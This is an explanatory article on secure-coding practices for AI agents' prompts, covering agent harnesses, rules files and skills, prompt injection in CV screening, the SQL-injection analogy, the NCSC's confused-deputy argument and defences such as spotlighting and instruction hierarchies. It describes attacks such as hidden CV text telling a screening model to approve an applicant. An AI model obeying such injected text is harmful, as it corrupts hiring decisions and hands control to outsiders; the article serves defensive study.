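# Secure-coding practices for the prompts and instructions of AI agents

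## What instructions does an AI agent run on, and how can they be attacked?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can call tools (a web search, a file editor, an email account) and act on the results. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers steer an agent mainly through plain-language text, including standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and notes on the project. While it works, the agent also reads text that its developers have never seen, such as web pages, emails and job applications.

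Secure coding is the set of practices programmers use to protect ordinary software from hostile input, careless changes and faulty third-party components. An agent's written instructions are like a program in that editing them changes what the system does. How far these practices apply to the instructions depends a good deal on what exactly the model receives and who wrote it.

### The agent loop

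Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It assembles each request, sends it to the model, runs any tools the model's reply calls for and sends the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness combines the user's message with its own instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the shell tool and gives a command for printing the README. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the request, and sends the whole request again. This loop can run for hundreds of calls, and it stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

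According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only produces a structured request, and other software carries it out. This helps security because ordinary code stands between the model's output and any real effect, and that code can block the request. How much of that code the developer controls depends on the tool. Calls to tools the developer has defined go to the developer's own program. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers do the work and return the result directly to the model, and the developer's program usually sees it only afterwards.

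Codex also repeats the entire conversation in every request, so each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A hostile sentence that gets in at the third step is therefore still present at the thirtieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation by replacing it with a shorter version to save space. Even then, the shorter version may preserve the hostile sentence.

### Who writes the parts of a request

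In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) used a local server to capture the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its main model. The agents use four request formats, all of which include a list of messages and a list of tool definitions. Three also have a field for top-level instructions. Paixão and colleagues use the term "instruction stack" for everything the harness supplies in these places, excluding the user's own words. In the Claude Code request that they print, the user's sentence makes up well under a thousandth of the text.

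Most people call an agent's top-level instructions its system prompt. A developer places these standing instructions before anything the user types. A company writes the system prompt for its own product, and the maker of the harness usually writes the one for a coding agent. OpenAI, for example, bundles a system prompt for each model with Codex, though a user can point the program to a different file.

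Then come the messages, each with a role attached. The application gives its instructions in system and developer messages, the user's typing goes into user messages, and whatever the model has already answered comes back as assistant messages. That is the theory, at least. Before Codex adds the user's request, it inserts up to four messages of its own:

- a developer message about file permissions and network access, which the harness builds from text that OpenAI ships;
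- an optional developer message from the user's configuration file;
- an optional user message that gathers standing instructions from several sources;
- a user message that states the working directory and the user's shell.

So two messages can carry the user's label even though the user typed neither of them into the conversation. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, the coding agents from Google and Alibaba, both sometimes even insert a line in the assistant role, thanking the user for the context, that the model never produced. A role is therefore poor evidence of who wrote a piece of text. In Bolin's account, it indicates how much weight the text should get, with system messages getting the most and assistant messages the least.

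Tool definitions have no role. Each one gives a tool's name, a description in plain language and the format of its arguments. The list in Codex includes tools from the harness, tools from OpenAI's servers and tools that the user has connected, usually through MCP (Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data). Whoever supplies a connected tool normally supplies its description too. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so it has only the definition and the tool's results to rely on. The format doesn't require a tool's description to match its name or arguments. Bolin's sample list, for example, includes a tool named "get-forecast" that takes a latitude and a longitude but is described as providing weather alerts for a US state.

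Tool results are absent from the first request and accumulate with each later step. A file contains text from whoever wrote it, and a web page or inbox may contain text from anyone. In Anthropic's format, the harness marks tool results as such but returns them inside a message with the user role, so a stranger's web page can have the same role as the user's own request.

### Templates, rules files and skills

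Developers seldom write a prompt afresh for each use. They write a prompt template, fixed instruction text with placeholders that a program fills in at run time. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, reproduce one from the open-source project pyspark-ai. Slightly shortened, it runs:

```
Given a Query and a list of Google Search Results, return the link ... {columns}

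Query:{query}

Google Search Results:
{search_results}

... the url link only
```

The program takes `columns` from its own configuration and `query` from the user. `search_results` comes from outside and consists largely of text that web page owners chose. The program joins everything into a single text for the model, where only wording and layout distinguish the developer's sentences from those written by strangers.

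Coding agents also take standing instructions from rules files, which are stored in a project's folder with the code. AGENTS.md is an open format for these files, and its maintainers count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Their short sample file covers how to install the project's dependencies and run its tests, and includes style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them. Because the file is copied along with the project, anyone whose change the project accepts can add instructions for the agents that people later use on it.

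Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file named CLAUDE.md for the same purpose. An organisation's IT department, the individual user and the project team can each write one, and the harness joins these files and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes their content as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code also keeps a file of notes that the model writes as it works, based partly on the user's corrections, and loads the opening of that file at the start of every session.

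A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic created and later released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. It loads the full instructions when a task matches the description. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the names and descriptions go in the system prompt, but in the Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues print, they appear in a separate system message after the user's words. The discrepancy is small, but anyone who wants to know what an agent received, and where, has to look at the request.

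### The recruiting assistant

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a tool for recruiters. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and the program supplies each candidate's CV as input. One candidate's CV includes text, hidden from human readers, that instructs the model to approve the application regardless of its other instructions. If the model complies, someone with no account on the system has changed what it does.

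This is called prompt injection, which happens when a model acts on untrusted content as if it were an instruction. Untrusted content is text from a party with no authority to instruct the agent. The recruiting case is indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in material that the system processes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application.

By David C's own definition, the fault lies earlier, with developers who join their instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had kept the two apart. Current models do not enforce such a boundary. The recruiting tool is therefore unsound from the day it ships, even if no candidate ever tries to attack it. This definition is more useful to people who write prompts, because developers can change how they assemble a prompt but can do little about what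 candidates put in their CVs.

The hidden text can reach the model in different ways. A simple scoring program would paste the CV into a placeholder in a template. An agent might instead be asked to go through a folder of applications, and would call a tool to open each file and receive the CV as a tool result. The possible harm depends on which tools the model can use. A program that only returns a score can be wrong about one candidate, or about several if one CV affects the scoring of the rest. If the assistant can also send email or open other applicants' files, David C advises developers to consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

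Hiring is an unusually clear case of prompt injection because, as *ResumeShield* (2026) points out, applicants supply and fully control the document on which they are assessed. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the systems of hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Some 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, over 17 months, and the rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems over six and a half years. About 1% contained hidden insertions. That share spiked in 2024 and has since slipped a little, but the number of such CVs has kept rising with the volume of applications.

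More than 90% of those insertions were hidden lists of skills or invented experience, with no explicit instruction to the model. They might work just as well on a simple keyword-matching program. Zhang and colleagues still count them as prompt injection and call them data injection. A stricter definition, which requires the model to act on the text as an instruction, would exclude most of them. By the study's round figures, about two thousand CVs had hidden content, and fewer than two hundred contained an instruction to the model. These are counts of attempts, and we can infer little from them about how many candidates benefited. Still, a developer who guards only against instructions in a CV has not prepared for the more common form of cheating.

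The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when more than one person arrived at the idea. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May. Ten days later, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services that wrap OpenAI's GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old attack in which a stranger's input runs as a database command, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) independently proposed the same name on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside published examples. Willison was worried because programmers were building software on GPT-3 by joining strings of text, which put a user's words in the same string as the developer's. He has since credited @himbodhisattva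 with coining the term.

Indirect prompt injection got its name in February 2023 from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues), which observed that earlier work had assumed an attacker who prompts the model directly. Once a model retrieves documents, anyone who can plant text in a document it is likely to retrieve can affect other people's sessions without having access to them.

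### The practices of secure coding

The Secure Software Development Framework is the usual official reference for ordinary software in the United States. NIST, the national standards institute, issued version 1.1 in February 2022, and *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft successor released for comment. The framework sorts its advice into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing releases with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain. NIST does not intend it as a checklist. A team that uses no compiler can ignore the practice on configuring one, and some practices may not apply to a team that writes prompts.

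Five practices matter most for an agent's instructions.

- **Input validation** checks that incoming data has the properties a program needs to process it safely; without it, warns MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an attacker can craft input that the rest of the program does not expect and may even get it to run code of the attacker's choosing.
- **Least privilege** gives each part of a system only the access its task needs, so that a fault or a break-in at one point does limited damage elsewhere.
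- **Review** puts a proposed change in front of someone other than its author before the change takes effect.
- **Dependency control** keeps track of the components that a program takes from other people, including where each one came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.
- **Testing** runs the program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do, and a regression test repeats the comparison after every change to catch anything that has stopped working.

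## Are prompts a kind of code?

All five practices were developed for code. A developer's prompt does much the same job as a program, but the model that carries it out provides few of the guarantees that secure coding relies on. The advice to "treat prompts as code" can also mean quite different things, and the meaning determines which practices follow.

### What counts as a program

*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a definition of a program from research on people who write software for their own use. Ko and colleagues define a program as "a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs" and that a device with computing power can execute or interpret. It does not have to be in a programming language. In the adapted definition, a prompt program accepts variable inputs, a model could interpret it to perform specified actions or produce output,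 and it runs inside a software application. The paper's example is a prompt in a video-meeting service that takes a transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines.

A system prompt is easy to see as code. A recruiting assistant's instructions, for example, stay the same while the CVs change, and a program sends both to the model. *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024) compares the system prompt to a software function for this reason, and concludes that the prompt has the same security and robustness requirements as any other software.

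A one-off question to a chatbot doesn't fit the comparison with code. Someone who pastes an error message into ChatGPT and asks what went wrong has written a prompt for a single case, with no variable inputs and no application around it. As Guy and colleagues point out, the chat leaves behind nothing that anyone can reuse or share, so there is little to version or test.

Tool descriptions and rules files are harder to classify. A tool description is closest to a function declaration, the line of code that gives a function's name and arguments to the rest of the program, except that the model also acts on the wording. It has no placeholders and sets no task. A rules file is closer to configuration, settings that change how a program behaves without being a program themselves. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 rules files from 1,925 code repositories, supports this comparison because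 it found that developers maintain the files in short bursts and add text far more readily than they delete it.

Both make more sense as parts of a larger program, the whole instruction stack, which takes the user's request and the tool results as inputs. Two research agendas draw the boundary in a similar place. De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Engineering*, use "prompt artifact" for all the instructions and context that someone deliberately assembles for a task. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, also includes the code that retrieves and formats text, the settings that control the model's output and the choice of model. On Dingler's view, a team that switches models has changed its program even if nobody has edited the prompt, so a reviewer who looks only at the prompt file would miss the change.

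This definition leaves a gap for security because it classifies texts by their intended use, which doesn't determine whether a model acts on them. The hidden sentence in a CV is not a prompt program, since it has no variable inputs and no application of its own, yet the model may act on it. A one-off request to a coding agent isn't a prompt program either, but it can still lead to deleted files. Knowing that a text is a program helps a developer decide how to maintain it but is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

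### What experienced prompt writers can predict

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 45 minutes each. All had built at least one prompt program, and the medians were ten prompt programs and eight and a half years of programming experience. Seventeen opened their most recent prompt during the interview and talked through it. The interviews yielded 15 observations about how people write, debug and test prompts.

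The finding most relevant to security is that eleven interviewees were not always confident that they understood how the model would behave. Programmers come to understand code largely by reading it and asking colleagues about it, but the interviewees learned how the model behaved by running the prompt and looking at the output. The eleven included people who had written 35 and 40 prompt programs, so practice had not solved the problem. Interviewees also held contradictory beliefs. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to improve the results, while three thought examples made the output repetitive or too close to the samples.

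Eight participants reported that a prompt had suddenly got worse during development, often after they added new requirements and the model began to disregard old ones. If the model disregards a security rule, reading the prompt won't reveal the problem, because the rule is still there. One participant tried to stop a model from revealing its instructions by adding a mild threat about the trouble that would follow if it did. In ordinary software, a developer would keep a secret where the program could not print it.

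Reviewers also have less to check a prompt against. Teams usually write the requirements for ordinary software separately from its code, so a reviewer can compare the two. A prompt serves as both the requirements and the implementation, so a reviewer who has only the prompt may have no way to notice a missing rule.

The sample is small, the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, and several participants described work with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liang and colleagues expect fragile wording to matter less as models improve, but they expect ambiguity will still make small details matter and errors hard to trace.

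Later work suggests that they were right about the second part. A follow-up study by Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, compiled 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt, then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list. The tools left 16 of the 50 unaddressed, including four of the most important. Some may never be fully addressed, according to the study, because models are opaque and their outputs vary. *Synapse* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a system that repairs agent skills automatically. Because "no static relation predicts the effect of an edit", the system has to check each edit by running the skill.

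### Ten differences from ordinary software

*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces such difficulties to the language developers write in and the runtime environment, the system that executes a program. For a prompt, it treats the model as the runtime environment. The first three rows of the table concern language and the other seven concern the runtime.

| | Ordinary software | Prompts |
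|---|---|---|
| Structure | Strict syntax with defined meanings | Free-form text |
| Explicitness | Code states its behaviour explicitly | Meaning depends on context |
| Correctness | Formal specifications; a syntax error is fatal | No universal standard; a typo can quietly change the meaning |
| Determinism | The same input usually gives the same output | The same prompt can give different outputs |
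| Human-like traits | Mechanical execution | Tone, bias and social reasoning affect the result |
| Capability limits | Well defined | Unclear and changing |
| Error handling | Error messages and a trace of the fault | An answer of some kind, with no explicit error |
| Execution control | Engineers can step through the code line by line | Engineers can only reword the prompt and try again |
| Access control | Permissions, memory protection, sandboxes | No firm internal boundaries |
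| Memory | The program allocates and releases it | None between sessions, unless other software supplies it |

Chen and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and acknowledge that they have not tested it in practice. Some of the contrasts are matters of degree. Ordinary software also has flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Agents now often have lasting memory, such as the notes that Claude Code keeps, though the harness stores it, not the model. The differences that matter most for securing an agent are ambiguity, non-determinism, missing error signals and weak access control.

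Natural language is ambiguous because its meaning depends on context and on knowledge that the writer leaves unstated. Suppose the recruiting assistant's instructions say never to share applicants' details outside the company. It is unclear whether this rules out sharing them with an outside recruitment agency, or sharing a summary with the names removed. Code that enforced the rule would have to settle both cases, perhaps crudely, and would treat them the same way every time, whereas a model interprets the instruction afresh on each run. Ambiguity also prevents the use of some security tools. Because code is explicit, software can trace how data moves through a program and flag places where a stranger's input could reach a dangerous operation. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can systematically analyse how a prompt influences a model's output in that way.

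A model chooses its words by probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is secure, and an attacker who fails can try again. If a hidden instruction worked on 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Chen and colleagues suggest that testers replace a strict pass or fail with a threshold, such as requiring outputs to be highly similar in at least 80% of runs. That seems reasonable for the style of a summary but too lenient for a rule about who may read an applicant's file.

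When ordinary software receives input it cannot handle, it can stop and report where the fault occurred. A model tends to produce an answer anyway, and the answer may be wrong in a way that is hard to see. If the recruiting assistant obeys hidden text in a CV, the recruiter gets a score that looks like any other. Unintended changes in a model's behaviour can be just as hard to notice. Dingler cites a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. An application that used the model for that task would have kept receiving answers. Dingler calls the accumulated result silent debt. Developers cannot define a failure if nobody has specified what the prompt should do, and they have no signal that its behaviour is getting worse unless someone measures it.

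Access control is the most serious of the four. An operating system can refuse to let a program open a file, whatever the program's instructions are. A model has no equivalent mechanism to stop one passage in a request from influencing how it treats another, or to keep a confidential passage out of its answer. Chen and colleagues say this leads to prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information.

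Their comparison is a little unfair, though, because it compares a model alone with a complete runtime environment. An agent's harness is ordinary software and can use permissions and sandboxes like any other program. *Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by enforcing parts of a skill in code. A written skill can tell an agent to reproduce a fault before trying to fix it, but nothing prevents the agent from skipping that step unless the rule is also in code. In the paper's code-repair skill, ordinary code at first shows the model only the evidence-gathering tool. It also checks the arguments of each repair action and prevents the agent from finishing until its fix has passed verification.

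This brings back access control over what the agent does, but a hostile passage could still affect which of the permitted actions the model chooses. Skills of this kind also take more work to write, since they need argument formats and Python code, while anyone can write instructions in English. *Formal Skill* mainly reports task scores and lower running costs, so the case for better security rests on the design.

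### Dijkstra's objection

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought formal notation made programming manageable, and that people who wanted to use natural language wrongly blamed the notation for the care that programming demands. Manipulating a formal text requires following only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. In his account, the naturalness of people's own language is the ease with which they can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

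He also doubted that a cleverer machine would mean less work for people. Communicating across an interface between a person and a machine is itself work, so the total amount of labour isn't fixed, and a badly chosen interface can add to the burden on both sides. Engineers had come to prefer narrow interfaces for this reason. He noted that high-level programming languages had already helped by making many silly mistakes produce an error message instead of a wrong answer. If computing had begun with natural language, he guessed, computer scientists would have needed a few thousand years to work their way back to a formal system.

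The usual reply is that programming in ordinary language now works. Liang and colleagues credit instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions in ordinary language, with making the practice feasible and widespread. Some evidence suggests that it also saves labour. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nightjar, a system that lets prompts inside a Python program read and change the program's variables directly. Programs written this way were about as accurate as manually written versions or 4 to 19% more accurate, and had 39.6% fewer lines of code on average. Dijkstra's doubt that such machines would make programming easier looks wrong for at least some tasks. However, Nightjar programs are still mostly Python, so a formal language still provides the structure around the prompts.

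His point about errors has held up much better. *FASTRIC* (2025) accepts that trained models can interpret unrestricted natural language, but finds that current prompting techniques include no way to check whether a model followed the prompt throughout a long exchange. It cites a 2024 test in which leading models' accuracy fell from 87.7% on the first turn of a conversation to 70.7% on the third. In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) call natural language a programming medium but say it lacks the grammar, fixed meanings and determinism of a programming language. They insist on separating the text of a skill from how a model interprets it, what happens on a particular run and whether the task succeeds. For example, a system prompt stating that the assistant never emails applicants is evidence of what the developer wanted, but someone would have to look at the runs to find out whether the assistant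 emails them.

Even Dijkstra's guess that people would work their way back to formality has some support. *FASTRIC* proposes a specification language for prompts, Chen and colleagues call for prompt compilers, and *Formal Skill* moves rules from prose into code. These researchers keep natural language for the parts of a task that need judgement and add formal structure where a mistake would be serious.

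Dingler argues that people use better models to build more ambitious systems, whose security does not improve with model quality alone. This answers the objection that better models might make secure-coding practices for prompts unnecessary. The argument is hard to assess as a general prediction, but it is more convincing for prompt injection, which Dingler regards as unsolved for as long as the model receives instructions and data through one channel.

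### Three meanings of "treat prompts as code"

The slogan "prompts are code" covers a description of what prompts do, a rule for managing them and a warning about attacks. A team could follow the management rule and still pass every CV to the model unchecked, or heed the warning about attacks and still keep no record of who last edited its system prompt.

Liang and colleagues describe some prompts as programs. If they are, developers should test them on many inputs, since a prompt that takes variable inputs will receive some that its writer never tried. The description also supports least privilege, because an agent's instructions can set off real actions, and a developer who cannot fully predict those actions has good reason to limit them. But a programmer's usual tools won't necessarily work on prompts. A compiler needs strict syntax and a line-by-line debugger needs steps that an engineer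 can inspect, and a prompt has neither. A reviewer can still read a prompt and spot an instruction that should not be there, but can't reliably tell what a harmless-looking edit will do.

Used as a management rule, the slogan means that teams should version prompts and review changes to them, as Amazon Web Services advises. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the rule to files such as AGENTS.md and adds that teams should sign them so that anyone can detect tampering. Developers often copy these files between projects, and attackers have already used hidden characters in them to manipulate the code that agents write. The paper also advises teams to retest security-critical tasks whenever the underlying model changes. Dingler recounts how, in May 2025, a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put political content into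 thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and making review of changes mandatory.

Regression testing is harder for prompts than for ordinary code. De Martino and colleagues list as an open problem how to define a regression when outputs vary even if the prompt has not changed. Their agenda draws on a workshop exercise with six participants, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how many practitioners face it. Dingler proposes that teams first write down a statistical standard, such as at least 95% of outputs having the required format on a fixed set of examples, and argues that "regression" has no meaning for a prompt without one. Cost also discourages teams from testing prompts often, because every run requires paid model calls, whereas rerunning ordinary tests costs almost nothing.

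Even if a team manages its own prompts well, its review process won't cover the hidden text in a CV, because that text arrives at run time, after the developers have approved everything they wrote. Versioning would correctly show that nobody had tampered with the assistant's instructions, but it wouldn't help against the hidden text.

Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in the Google Cloud newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, put "Treat prompts like code" at the head of their advice on protecting models. Under that heading they recommend an AI firewall, a service that inspects every input for malicious intent and every output for leaks of sensitive data. They don't mention versions, reviewers or tests there. They also use "prompt" differently from Liang and colleagues, for whom a prompt program is something a developer writes. Curry and Chuvakin are concerned with any text that reaches the model,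 including text from an attacker, so their advice is closer to treating incoming text as if it could run.

The same passage calls prompt injection "the new SQL injection", but only in terms of how easy it is for attackers to use. That similarity doesn't necessarily mean the same defences will work, and David C's post for the NCSC rejects the comparison as a guide to defence.

In practice, the warning means validating both inputs and outputs. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), the technical paper behind the newsletter, describes several ways to do this. Google's firewall screens for injection attempts and malicious links. A second, faster model can judge a user's message before the main model receives it, and a gateway can block known patterns and limit the size and rate of requests. A size limit is validation in the traditional sense, because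 ordinary code applies it and gives the same answer every time. The second model is a language model reading untrusted text, so its judgments can vary, and its mistakes may be hard to tell from correct judgments.

Least privilege doesn't follow from inspecting text, and the technical paper handles it as a separate control on agents' permissions.

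## Can instructions be separated from data, as in a database query?

*How Google approaches critical security topics* (2026), by Royal Hansen, a vice-president of engineering at Google, compares managing the risk of prompt manipulation to managing the risk of SQL injection. SQL is the language most programs use to give commands to a database, and programmers know how to stop SQL injection. If the same remedy worked for prompts, a developer could pass any CV to a model without worrying about instructions hidden in it.

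### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a recruiting website looks up the status of an application by the candidate's name. A careless program builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT status FROM applicants WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for a candidate called Smith but breaks for one called O'Brien, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database tries to interpret the rest of the name as SQL. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by entering a "name" that ends the quotation and continues with a command.

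OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, recommends a parameterised query instead:

```
SELECT status FROM applicants WHERE name = ?
```

The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the name will go. The database interprets the command as an instruction to search one table, compare one column with one value and return one field. The program supplies the name separately, after the database has interpreted the SQL, so the database only compares the name with those in the table. If an attacker submits SQL as the name, the database searches for a candidate whose name is that text.

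A placeholder can stand only for a value. If users need to choose a table or a sort order, OWASP advises developers to check the choice against a fixed list. The database also doesn't check whether users are entitled to the value they supply, so someone can still type another candidate's name. This is one reason OWASP also recommends least privilege.

OWASP strongly discourages an older method called escaping, in which the program alters dangerous characters in the input and then joins it to the query as before. OWASP calls the method frail and says it is not guaranteed to stop every injection. Most ways of marking off a CV inside a prompt are more like escaping than like a parameterised query.

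### What the model receives

The recruiting assistant's template looks a little like a parameterised query, with fixed instructions for scoring a CV followed by a placeholder, `{cv}`. But the program fills the placeholder by joining the CV's text to the instructions. Software then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the same token gets the same embedding wherever it appears, so the word "write" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in a candidate's CV.

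The model processes these numbers through attention, which updates each position with a weighted sum of information from the positions before it. Pant and colleagues split that sum by source. Simplified, it is:

```
update = sum over instruction tokens (weight × content)
       + sum over CV tokens (weight × content)
```

Training determines how the model sets the weights. The model can learn to give a CV's sentences little influence over what it does next, but it can't ignore the CV altogether, because it has to read the CV to score it.

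The harness can also put the CV in its own message. The model's software places special marker tokens around each message to indicate its role, and well-written software stops a CV from containing a real marker. This resembles a parameterised query, but a database's code allows a supplied value to be treated only as a value, whereas a model has only learned from examples how to respond to each marker. Text that imitates a marker can sometimes mislead it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

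### The NCSC's argument

David C, writing for the NCSC, accepts that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike at first but argues that the resemblance is dangerous. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. The engine already handles the two differently, so a parameterised query only has to enforce that distinction.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can try to detect attacks, train the model to favour real instructions or highlight which text is data, but in David C's view these methods try to add a distinction to a technology that lacks one. David C infers that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

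Developers should therefore stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". They should make attacks less likely and less harmful, and whoever owns the risk should understand that some of it will remain. A language model may be unsuitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The post moves from "next token" to "no complete fix" with too little support. A model that predicts tokens can still learn to treat instructions and data differently, and current models do so to some extent. The argument depends on nobody being able to guarantee that the learned difference will hold for every input.

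Pant and colleagues set out to prove this. They require that a model's decisions about refusing requests, calling tools and saving to memory stay the same when untrusted text changes in form but not in meaning. They then consider the best possible attempt to tell, from the numbers inside the model, whether a passage came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, its error rate is:

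```
error = ½ × (1 − D)
```

Here D is the total variation distance between the numbers for trusted and untrusted text, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while there are endless ways to rephrase or encode a passage, so training can't guarantee that the model will handle them all correctly.

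This result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will fail. The paper also assumes, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the numbers deep inside a model. The theorem doesn't apply to systems designed to keep the two separate, such as a model with separate encoders for instructions and data, or an outside program that decides which tool calls to allow. David C's claim is about current models, and the proof supports it within that limit.

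### The confused deputy

The other half of the NCSC's argument relies on a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and described as "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded statistics, and the company kept its billing records there too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the file, even though the customer did not.

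Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant updating the compiler whenever someone added a sensitive file. The engineers first gave the compiler a command for switching between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

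The solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler uses that capability to write debugging output and its own to write statistics. A customer who knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it cannot direct the debugging output there.

This works because the compiler writes its debugging output at known points in its code, where a programmer can attach the right authority. The model behind the recruiting assistant has no such points. It produces a tool call from a single computation over the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV, with no record of whose wishes the call serves. David C therefore thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model. They can still apply least privilege by restricting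 what the harness lets the model do, but the model remains just as easy to confuse.

### Marking the data in the prompt

One way to build a boundary anyway is to make untrusted text look different. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this at Microsoft:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text.
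- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between the words all the way through, so a CV might contain "managed^a^team^of^six".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can decode.

In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. The rates were slightly higher when the model answered questions about the documents, at 8.0% with datamarking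 and 1.8% with encoding. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the most capable models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models dated from 2023 and all the attacks were variations on one simple pattern that nobody had adapted to the defence. Hines and colleagues anticipated that attackers would learn the marking scheme, and suggested choosing a new marker at random for each request. A marker of five symbols drawn from a set of 30 has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible values. That makes it very hard to guess, but doesn't ensure that the model will follow the marking scheme.

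They compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as people's voices. Engineers moved the control tones to other frequencies, which stopped conversations from setting them off by accident, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Only moving the signals to a separate channel prevented this. Spotlighting is like the change of frequency, so it should help most with accidents, such as an assistant trying to arrange a call because a covering letter asked its human reader to arrange one.

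Microsoft (2025) still recommends spotlighting but classes it as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not prevent all of them. The company says it designs its systems so that customers are not harmed even if some injections succeed.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Another approach is to teach the model which instructions to prioritize. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages take priority over user messages, which take priority over tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

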